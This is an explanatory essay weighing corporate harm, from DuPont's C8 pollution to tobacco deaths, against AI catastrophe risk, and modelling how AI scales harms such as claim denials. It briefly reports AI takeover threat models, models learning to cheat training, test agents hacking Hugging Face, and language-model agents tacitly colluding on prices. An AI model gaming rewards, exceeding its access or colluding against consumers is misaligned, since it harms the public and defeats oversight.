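# Corporate harm and AI risk: which deserves priority, and whether AI is special

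## What the dispute is about and who takes which side

In May 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* that artificial intelligence is dangerous to the extent that it increases the power of capitalism. His essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", appeared while well-known researchers were warning that AI might one day escape human control, and Chiang thought they feared the wrong thing. Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* reproduces the key passage, in which Chiang dismisses a famous thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paper clips and says the real doomsday is "A.I.-supercharged corporations" destroying the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholders. Critics of the technology industry and people who work on AI safety have argued over versions of this claim ever since. The dispute is about where money, attention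 and law should go first.

Chiang compares AI to management consultants. As NAB Amplify recounts the essay, McKinsey and similar firms helped make mass layoffs a normal way to raise share prices and executive pay. AI could give managers a cheap replacement for workers and also an excuse, because a company can say that it only followed the algorithm. Chiang uses "capitalism" to mean the growing concentration of wealth, and he leaves open whether that concentration is intrinsic to capitalism.

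The most important step in Chiang's essay, which Schneier (2023) quotes at length in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, concerns an AI that is entirely obedient and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. Many researchers would count that as success, but Chiang replies that such a system could still do as much harm as McKinsey has. He adds that building an AI that offers only benign solutions would not help, because large companies would buy whichever product did more for shareholder value. Better engineering does not answer this argument, because it is about what customers would choose. The argument shows fairly convincingly that obedience is not enough. But it gives no reason to think that disobedience cannot happen, and Chiang's opening claim depends on that too. He doubts that AI will develop goals of its own, but the McKinsey comparison does not support that doubt.

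### Three questions that people run together

Chiang conflates which harm is larger or more urgent with whether AI changes the harm that firms do. Later critics have added a third question, whether AI companies gain by calling their product special.

Suppose a health insurer buys an AI system that does exactly what it is told. The insurer tells it to cut payouts, so it finds lawful grounds to refuse many more claims, and some patients die because they don't get treatment. AI has then increased the harm this firm does. But the example doesn't settle how that harm compares with the risk of a catastrophe that kills billions, because it provides no evidence about how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose also that the head of the company that built the system has said on television that its next model might end the world, and that the insurer bought the product partly because this sounded impressive.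 The warning would have helped sell the product, but it could still be true.

*Corporate harm* is death, injury or loss caused by firms' products or conduct, whether or not they are legal, so the insurer's refusals count. Much corporate harm is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who profit from the activity (factory smoke is the textbook case). *Defence contractors*, companies that sell weapons, software or services to armed forces, are an awkward example because weapons are partly meant to kill and the buyer is usually a government. The other side of the comparison is *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

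The *break-even probability* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe at which its expected deaths equal those from a known, continuing harm. If the harm kills D people a year and the catastrophe would kill N, the break-even probability is D/N. In an invented example, if the harm kills 800,000 people a year and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000 a year. Someone who counts only deaths and thinks the true chance is higher should expect more harm from the catastrophe. Whether to work on it first also depends on how much good the work would do.

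AI might change things in two basic ways, by making old harms worse or by bringing new ones. *Amplification* is AI making an existing kind of harm larger, faster, cheaper or harder to stop, as with the insurer. An *AI-specific risk* arises from what AI systems themselves do, and would remain even if their owners meant well. Its usual source is *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. The distinction matters more now that companies sell *AI agents*, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little human direction. A chatbot can draft a refusal letter for a person to send, while an agent can send ten thousand of them itself. The line between the two kinds of harm is not always sharp, because a company that rushes out a misaligned agent to beat a rival is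 partly responsible for whatever the agent does.

*AI exceptionalism* is the view that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, or that law and policy should treat it differently. A person can hold one of these views without the other. Its main rival is the *normal technology view*, which holds that AI is transformative in the way electricity was, and that people and institutions set the pace of its effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Critics suspect that exceptionalism benefits AI companies by impressing investors and by opening the way to *regulatory capture*, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. An example would be a licence that only the largest companies can afford. The *distraction hypothesis* is the causal claim that attention to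 existential risk from AI reduces attention to present harm. Evidence that the two kinds of concern rose together would count against it, whatever anyone's motives were.

### Four positions

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), hold perhaps the most thorough version of the view that present harm comes first. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, describe the industry's enthusiasts and its prophets of doom as fundamentally alike, because both believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. They call the evidence for the doom scenarios thin, even nonexistent. Bender also objects to the term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, whose organisers wanted a label that would group unrelated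 problems and appeal to a funder. The term still covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs and chatbots. If she is right, "the risk from AI" is not a single risk, and ranking it against corporate harm makes little sense without specifying the technology.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and the Canadian critic Paris Marx have also put the power of technology companies ahead of talk of extinction. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) is sceptical of what the industry says about its own future and sees the companies' environmental damage as the greater threat.

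People in this camp share a conclusion but disagree about how capable AI is. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) blames present damage partly on hype, saying that it has encouraged armies and hospitals to use tools that are not ready and that people new to the technology believe its mistakes. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* grants that malign users could use AI to disrupt essential internet services or even to get help building biological weapons, but still treats extinction as a misleading frame. The disagreement matters because misplaced trust in weak tools and misuse of powerful ones call for different remedies.

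Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at almost everything. He puts AI catastrophe first with little qualification. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he argues that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, which makes them unpredictable and hard to control, and that humanity would not get a second try if it failed with superintelligence. He wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

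Paul Christiano is harder for critics to categorise. He helped invent the method of training on human feedback that made modern chatbots possible, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano hopes they will do better. He worries that training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), a takeover in his sense includes AI overpowering governments and making the decisions in a domain that humans used to control. That need not involve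 extinction. He would slow development now and relies on transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, whereas Soares asks for a ban.

His sense of urgency comes partly from mathematics, where he judges that AI produced more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. That record is hard to reconcile with critics' common claim that these systems are elaborate autocomplete. The coin-flip estimate is harder to defend. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of AI killing humanity completely unquantifiable and regards percentages as guesswork presented as mathematics. This is a fair objection to precise estimates, but it also applies to a confident "almost zero".

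The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander sides with Soares and Christiano, and he was arguing against Chiang long before the McKinsey essay. His Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers a 2017 piece in which Chiang argued that Silicon Valley was unknowingly describing itself when it expressed fear of superintelligence.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, thinks the two camps are largely fighting over the same problem. He interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people for his Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), and published long extracts from it in his newsletter, Obsolete, as *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. Lovely takes extinction seriously, citing a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or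 a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He thinks people would build such a system for economic reasons. Employers would badly want an AI that could do most human work without drawing wages or joining a union. By the time a system was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and it might be harder to shut down than the New York Stock Exchange. Lovely sees the important divide as the one between those who want AI to be more profitable and those who want it to be more human.

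Someone can accept most of this and still doubt that profit is the root cause. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without shareholders, and rivalry between states could drive a race for AI too. Still, a firm that automates keeps the wages it saves, while a government also has to deal with the workers who lost those wages. Competition for profit may well speed up the race without being its only cause.

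Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake everything and expecting business as usual. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society feels the effects. They place many AI chief executives in the same quadrant as some of the industry's strongest critics, since both groups expect superintelligence to override any institutions in its way. Bender and Hanna also group boosters with doomers but, unlike Kapoor and colleagues, they deny that the technology is powerful.

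### From the extinction statement to the autumn of 2026

On 30 May 2023, less than four weeks after Chiang's essay, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that made extinction a mainstream topic. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the pioneering AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. People could cite the chief executives' signatures as evidence that the statement was a sales pitch, or the professors' as evidence that it was not. The release also called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing,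 so the organisers were not asking people to choose between that and preventing extinction.

The editors of *Nature* did see a choice between present and future risks, and headlined their June 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price found this close to reckless. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that the editors had nothing like the expertise to show that this one was improbable enough. He also asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Price is right that we learn little about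 how probable a danger is from who profits from the warning. Caring about both risks does not fully settle which deserves priority, because time and money are limited. Price grants this, and thinks it favours studying the risks together.

Discussion of the subject then faded. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described 2023 as a period that had passed and said people were now using AI to plan their children's birthday parties.

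The dispute resumed within months. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and on 8 September a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly quit Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. People on the left then argued with each other as much as with the industry. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), in *The Nation*, calls for fear and aggressive regulation. Two days later *Jacobin* published Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which treats the extinction warnings as a claim by AI insiders that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. *Jacobin* also ran the opposite case that month.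 *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) concedes that the industry has a record of expensive hype, but argues that this record does not make the danger any less real.

In October, while the argument was still going on, Christiano told reporters that humans would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would then have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

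## How the pursuit of profit causes harm, and how much

The case for putting corporate harm first rests on two claims, that a firm can sometimes make more money by hurting people than by taking care not to, and that the resulting deaths number many millions a year. The evidence for the first claim is good, though the most detailed evidence comes from a single case. The second claim depends heavily on which deaths one blames on companies.

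### When harm pays

Suppose a factory can save $10 million by dumping its waste in a river, and the waste does $50 million of damage to people downstream. The damage is an externality, so it does not appear in the factory's accounts. Courts and regulators exist partly to make companies pay for such damage. If the factory were certain to pay the full $50 million straight away, dumping would lose its owners $40 million.

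But perhaps nobody will find out. Economists write the condition for profitable harm roughly like this:

B > p × (L + R)

Here B is the firm's gain, p is the chance that someone detects the harm and makes the firm pay, L is the legal penalty, and R is the business the firm would lose through a damaged reputation. Harm is profitable when the left side is larger. If p is 30 percent and R is zero, the factory's expected penalty is $15 million, so dumping still loses money. A large enough penalty can therefore deter harm even when detection is imperfect.

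Delay can make a penalty too small to deter harm. A firm that has to pay in 20 years can invest the money in the meantime, so at an interest rate of 7 percent, a $50 million penalty due then costs only about $13 million today. With a 30 percent chance of having to pay, the expected cost is less than $4 million, and dumping becomes profitable. In 2025, three companies descended from chemical maker DuPont agreed to pay the state of New Jersey $875 million over 25 years for pollution. The companies put the present value at about $500 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemours, DuPont and Corteva Agree to $875M PFAS Settlement with New Jersey*.

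*Limited liability*, the rule that a company's owners do not have to cover its debts, caps the loss. If the factory's company has only $20 million, it cannot pay more than that, and the expected penalty falls to $6 million even without any delay. The owners can lower the cap by paying themselves dividends while a claim is pending. Lobbying can reduce the other terms. A rule that excuses the factory from testing its waste might halve the chance of detection, which would cut the original $15 million to $7.5 million. In this example, delay, limited liability or lobbying alone would make dumping profitable, and a real firm may benefit from more than one.

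None of this requires malice, but it does assume that managers care only about money, and many don't. A decent manager may give up the $10 million, but then has to compete with a factory that has lower costs.

### DuPont's sums

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) applies this condition to DuPont, using thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used PFOA, a chemical it called C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the surrounding area. C8 does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. An independent panel of scientists later linked it to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

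By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the company monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not alert the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from the area, and the samples contained C8. That May, executives met to choose between giving up C8, continuing with an incinerator to cut emissions, and continuing without one. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to give it up. They continued without the incinerator, and production more than doubled.

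Shapira and Zingales converted the costs and benefits of this decision into 1984 money:

| Quantity | Main inputs | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from using C8 | $100–200 million a year until 2013 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $1 million to build, $1 million a year to run | $18.8 million |
| Harm to neighbours' health | Six diseases among 70,000 people | $369 million |
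| Legal penalties | About $1.14 billion, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017 | About $100 million |

The incinerator was clearly worthwhile for society, because it cost about one-twentieth as much as the harm. The estimate of harm is deliberately low, because it covers only the six nearest water districts, generally uses the bottom of the scientists' ranges, and leaves out environmental damage.

DuPont's shareholders were concerned with the penalty, which was much smaller than the harm even if detection was certain. Spending $19 million to avoid a $100 million penalty makes sense only if the chance of having to pay is above 19 percent. The penalty was small in 1984 terms mainly because it would come due so much later. At the 9.8 percent interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984.

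The 19 percent threshold moves around with the assumptions, though not wildly. The $18.8 million is what the incinerator would cost if it ran for ever. Running it only until 2013 would cost about $15 million and lower the threshold to about 15 percent. On the other hand, the article's appendix quotes a ten-year interest rate of 13.5 percent for the month of the meeting, and using that rate throughout raises the threshold to about 27 percent. (The authors also make a small slip in adding up the discount rate for profits, but the threshold does not depend on profits.)

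Later penalties matter less than their size suggests. In 2023 DuPont and its offshoots paid $1.19 billion to American water utilities and $110 million to Ohio, according to ChemAnalyst's *Chemours, DuPont, and Corteva Reach $875M PFAS Settlement with New Jersey*. Chemours, which DuPont created in 2015 to take over the business that used C8, reached a further settlement in June 2026 that will cost it at least $450 million. These sums and the New Jersey payments cover other places and other chemicals, so counting them all against the 1984 decision would overstate the penalties for it. Even counting them in full would lower the threshold only to about 12 percent.

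### What the executives could have expected

Nobody knows how likely the executives thought detection was. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have looked unlikely, because it took a run of luck to hold the company to account. A farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection, and he spotted a single passing reference to C8 among tens of thousands of documents. One of DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Finally, Bilott's team used settlement money to offer residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced a study of about 65,000 people. If each of these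 four things had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because any particular route to exposure seems unlikely in hindsight, and what matters is the chance that some route would lead there. Some of the lucky events also increased the penalty more than the chance of detection. The article has better evidence from the whole chemical industry. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered companies a limited amnesty for risks they had failed to report, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. A company in 1984 could therefore reasonably have expected to keep such a risk secret from its regulator.

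It is also uncertain how well the executives understood the harm. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure to C8 was not a health hazard, though the memo left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales find a pattern of continuing with a profitable chemical and declining to learn more about it, but they do not claim that senior managers consciously decided to hurt people. When DuPont's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Ignorance was useful to the company because it kept the condition's p low.

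DuPont and other large chemical companies lobbied to shape the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let existing chemicals stay in use without testing unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk. Usually only the manufacturer could supply that evidence. Congress did not require a systematic review of older chemicals until 2016. DuPont also hired former senior officials from the Environmental Protection Agency to handle its communications with regulators.

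Reputation, the R in the condition, did little to restrain anyone. By 2003, when serious press coverage began, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that the coverage had damaged the other ten. Chad Holliday, who ran the company for most of the 2000s, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability.

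Limited liability seems to have mattered least. DuPont could afford its penalties, and the judge in the main litigation warned that creating Chemours would not necessarily shield DuPont. Limited liability matters more when claims exceed what the company is worth, as when asbestos litigation bankrupted two large firms.

The incentive has persisted after C8. Associated Press' *US says chemical maker Chemours will pay $450M in penalties and relief* (2026) reports that Chemours broke pollution rules for over a decade at three plants, including Washington Works. In August 2025 a federal judge ordered that plant to stop its unlawful discharges into the Ohio River. Only $22.5 million of the $450 million is a civil penalty. The company will spend most of the rest on clean drinking water and pollution controls, and it may keep making chemicals in the same family as C8.

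Shapira and Zingales chose to study DuPont because it was rich, admired and careful of its reputation, so theory would predict good behaviour. If deterrence failed there, it can presumably fail at less respectable firms, but one case study cannot show how often. Many economists think deterrence usually works. In a 2022 poll of leading financial economists that the article cites, 47 percent denied that maximising profit creates significant externalities, while 30 percent agreed. The two sides may have different harms in mind. Deterrence works best when harm is immediate, certain and easy to trace, as when a bridge collapses, and works badly when illness appears decades later, scattered among people who have never heard of the chemical. Raising fines only partly helps in such cases, because bigger fines give a company more reason to hide what it knows. Shapira and Zingales therefore put more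 weight on rewarding employees who report pollution.

### The largest counts

The best-known estimate of the total comes from a series in the medical journal *The Lancet*. *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), a paper in that series, attributes 19 million deaths a year to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. The World Health Organization (WHO) was using the same figure by 2024, according to *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities*.

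The raw numbers come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates why people die in every country. Its researchers estimate how much a risk factor raises the death rate and how many people live with it. They then work out how many deaths would not have happened that year if everyone's exposure had been at the safest level. For example, if half of a population smoked and smoking doubled a person's chance of dying that year, a third of all deaths would count as smoking deaths. No one has to decide which individual smokers died of smoking. A death at 85 counts the same as one at 25, so the totals are a poor measure of how many years of life people lost.

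The abstract of the *Lancet* paper attributes at least a third of global deaths to the four industries. The introduction says a third of "preventable" deaths, which would be a smaller number. The abstract is right about the denominator, because the paper divides 19 million by the 56 million people who died of any cause in 2019 to get 34 percent.

Gilmore and colleagues regard 19 million as an underestimate because it leaves out products such as lead and prescribed opioids. They add 1.2 million deaths from harmful commercial practices. They also give a much higher total of 33 million, using larger estimates for some products: 11 million deaths from unhealthy diets, 10 million from fossil fuel pollution, 9 million from tobacco and 3 million from alcohol. This total is less trustworthy than the lower one, partly because unhealthy diets include eating too few vegetables, which is hard to blame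 on companies that sell unhealthy food. Adding the four numbers together also counts some people twice, since a heavy drinker who smokes can be counted under both tobacco and alcohol.

*The commercial determinants of health in Ireland* (Mialon, Larkin and colleagues, 2024) adapted the *Lancet* method to Ireland and estimated about 10,400 deaths a year. Tobacco accounts for 62 percent of them. The rest include about 1,000 deaths from red meat, 336 from salt and 535 from particles in outdoor air, whatever their source. The total is the sum of the deaths from each cause, with no correction for overlap. The tobacco figure is a sound basis for an argument about corporate harm. Blaming commerce for the red meat deaths takes more argument, since people ate plenty of red meat before there were food companies.

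In 2024, WHO's European office made a separate estimate that covered the same four products and some workplace dangers, namely injuries and exposure to substances that cause cancer or asthma. It attributed 2.7 million deaths a year to them, about 7,400 a day, or 24.5 percent of all deaths in the region. *How commerce influences health and oral health* (Chestnutt and Cope, 2026) and *Commercial determinants of health* (Sell, Nigg and colleagues, 2026) both report these figures.

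Europe's share is ten percentage points below the world's, which is a little odd because the European count includes workplace deaths and Europeans drink more than people elsewhere. Cleaner air may explain part of the gap, as may different decisions about which foods to include or about overlap. Either way, "a third" is best treated as a rough figure. Neither count includes people killed by weapons that companies sell.

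### How much of this the companies cause

These counts measure the harm done by products, though critics of corporations often quote them as measures of the harm companies cause. The Global Burden of Disease method compares the real world with one in which nobody smokes. Abolishing the tobacco companies would not produce that world, because many smokers would buy from someone else. Even now, about 10 percent of cigarettes smoked in the UK are illicit, according to Chestnutt and Cope.

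A fairer comparison would be with a world in which people could still buy these products, but nobody promoted them or fought the rules on them. Some evidence suggests this would make a real difference. When the British government put a levy on sugary soft drinks, with higher rates for more sugar, manufacturers changed their recipes, and the average sugar content of the drinks concerned fell by 46 percent between 2015 and 2020. The companies could evidently have used less sugar all along, so they could have prevented part of the harm. The published counts don't measure that part across all four industries, and 19 million is best read as the most that the sellers of these four products could be responsible for.

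It also matters who bears the harm. *Engaging with the Private Sector for Noncommunicable Disease Prevention and Control* estimates that tobacco kills over 8 million people a year, including more than 7 million tobacco users and about 1.2 million non-smokers exposed to other people's smoke. Only the non-smokers' deaths are externalities in the strict sense. Smokers' deaths are still corporate harm, but smokers chose to buy the product, whereas DuPont's neighbours did not know that C8 was in their water. This contrast is weaker than it sounds because nicotine is addictive, many smokers start young, and the industry spent decades casting doubt on the danger. Still, someone who objects mainly to firms imposing risks on people without their consent should start from a number well below 19 million.

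### What the same firms contribute

The counts are also gross figures. They include deaths from polluted air but don't subtract the lives saved by heating, ambulances and refrigerated medicine, much of which fossil fuels have so far helped to provide. Chestnutt and Cope credit fluoride toothpaste with most of the dramatic improvement in British teeth in the late twentieth century, and toothpaste manufacturers did most of the development and testing. Gilmore herself said in a University of Bath statement that most businesses contribute positively to health. Academic research on the subject probably gives a gloomier picture of commerce than a random sample of firms would. Lacy-Nichols, Nandi and colleagues note in *Conceptualising commercial entities in public health* that most of it has studied a narrow group, chiefly multinational sellers of tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food.

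Subtracting benefits from harms would greatly change the estimate for energy companies and hardly change it for cigarette makers. But a net figure shouldn't excuse harm that a company could have cheaply avoided while keeping the product's benefits. DuPont, for example, could have kept Teflon and nearly all of the profit from it by paying for an incinerator. Fossil fuels are a harder case because, for much of their history, there was no cheap way to get the energy without the pollution.

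### Whether capitalism is the cause

Gilmore and colleagues blame a "pathological system" as well as individual firms. They argue that deregulation and free trade since the late 1970s have let large multinational corporations grow rich enough to shape the rules in their own favour. Governments and families then pay for the illness these companies cause, which leaves them with less money and less power to resist, so the harm and the companies' power grow together.

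This theory does not easily explain the world's largest cigarette maker, the China National Tobacco Corporation, which belongs to the Chinese state, has no private shareholders, and holds a near-monopoly in the country with the most smokers. The *Lancet* paper counts state-owned enterprises as commercial entities, and its death count includes everyone who dies from tobacco, whoever sold it. The 19 million deaths therefore can't all be attributed to private ownership.

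Ownership might matter less than people expect, because the profit-and-penalty condition applies to any organisation that receives the revenue while somebody else suffers the harm, whether or not it has shareholders. A state monopoly may face an even lower chance of punishment than a private company, since its owner also writes the rules and runs the courts. Governments also have a financial interest in private tobacco industries. Tax makes up about 80 percent of the price of a British packet of cigarettes, though it also discourages smoking.

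Private multinationals seem to add harm of their own, mainly by fighting regulation in other countries. Gilmore and colleagues report that British American Tobacco paid politicians and civil servants in Africa, in one case spending as little as $3,000 to change legislation in Burundi. In the UK, 82 organisations with links to the tobacco industry opposed a plan for standardised packaging, which made the opposition look much broader than it was. A state monopoly that sells mostly at home has less reason to fight regulation abroad, though it may not need to lobby at home at all.

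The claim that harm and corporate power must keep reinforcing each other also does not fit tobacco well. Within a lifetime, as Chestnutt and Cope describe, Britain went from treating smoking as normal to banning it in public places, and Parliament has been working on a law against ever selling cigarettes to anyone born after 2008. Governments restricted rich and well-connected companies without abolishing private ownership, by changing what the companies could sell, where people could use it and its price. A government that bought the companies and kept selling cigarettes in the same way would probably save very few smokers.

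## How AI changes the scale of commercial harm

DuPont's executives decided in a single meeting to keep using the chemical C8. An insurer or a large landlord makes thousands of smaller decisions a day that can hurt someone, and AI is most likely to change decisions like these. A firm with AI has much the same incentive to do harm as before, but it can act on that incentive far more often, and fewer people may be in a position to object.

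### Four factors

The yearly harm from decisions of this sort is roughly a product:

H = n × h × d × u

Here n is the number of decisions a firm makes, h is the share of them that are harmful, d is the average damage from a harmful decision, and u is the share of harmful decisions that nobody stops or reverses. Doubling any one of these doubles the harm.

AI raises the number of decisions a company makes by making each one cheaper. An insurer that pays a nurse $50 to review a claim won't review a $40 claim, but it might review every claim if each review cost a cent. In 2023, private insurers in Medicare, the US programme for older people, made nearly 50 million decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance, close to two per member, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The government's own version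 of Medicare made about one per hundred members. Most of that gap comes from different rules and incentives, not from AI, but it shows how much the number of decisions can vary. Another insurer, Cigna, is being sued over a system that allegedly let its doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

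Finer targeting of individuals mostly raises h and d, because a firm can look for the people most likely to buy something that is bad for them or to overpay. Social media platforms choose audiences by age, location and viewing history. Tobacco companies have used these platforms to promote new products to more than 385 million people, including 16 million minors, according to *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities*. This is the number of people who saw the marketing, and it does not prove that an algorithm targeted children. Targeting can also raise u if a firm learns which customers never complain.

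Software also repeats the same error everywhere. Different clerks make different mistakes, so a person turned away by one company may be accepted by the next. If all the companies buy the same program, they will all turn that person away. The error rate h need not be higher, but d is higher because the victim has nowhere else to go. However, one correction fixes every copy of the program, whereas nobody can correct a thousand clerks at once.

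Finally, AI can raise u by replacing employees. Staff sometimes refuse instructions, bend rules for a desperate customer, or call a journalist. A firm that replaces a hundred reviewers with software and two supervisors has far fewer people who might do any of this. The same worry applies to armies that use software to pick targets.

The following numbers, all invented, describe a health insurer before and after it adopts AI:

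| Factor | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed in a year (n) | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share wrongly refused (h) | 4% | 3% |
| Average loss to the patient (d) | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Share of wrongful refusals that stand (u) | 70% | 90% |
| Yearly harm (H) | $28 million | $108 million |

The AI is more accurate than the staff were, and the average loss is smaller because the insurer now checks smaller claims too. Total harm still nearly quadruples, mainly because the insurer reviews five times as many claims. If it had used the AI only on the original 200,000 claims and kept enough staff to catch errors at the old rate, harm would have fallen to $21 million. A software seller may therefore be right that its product makes mistakes less often than people do, even if using the product increases total harm.

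The factors are not fully independent. A million refusals are more likely to attract lawyers and regulators than a hundred thousand, so u may fall as n rises. The formula also leaves out benefits, such as lower premiums from refusing unnecessary treatment.

### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each earn $100 a day at a high price and $60 a day at a competitive price. A station that undercuts its rival earns $130 that day. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, undercutting gains $30 once and loses $40 every day afterwards. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if:

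δ ≥ (130 − 100) / (130 − 60) ≈ 0.43

where δ is what a dollar earned tomorrow is worth to the owner today. Nearly everyone values tomorrow's dollar at more than 43 cents, so both stations can keep prices high without ever discussing it. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. American competition law mainly punishes agreements, and here there isn't one.

The theory shows that high prices can last, but not that two sellers will reach them, and human sellers often fail to. Older pricing algorithms could learn to reach them, but only after long and costly training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could do it without special training.

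In one experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave written plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding, punishing a rival, or the fact that the rival was a computer. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

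In this market the competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, the average price ended up at about 1.69. When they only repeated the importance of profit, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and the average price was 1.79, 22 percent above the competitive price.

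To find out why, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced a model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Inserting a sentence about undercutting lowered them by roughly the same amount. This is good evidence that the written plans affect prices, but weaker evidence that worries about price wars explain most of the effect, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mention a price war.

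A shopkeeper who uses AI could collude with other sellers without meaning to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it answered that it would not.

The high prices are quite fragile, though. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied the sellers:

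| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

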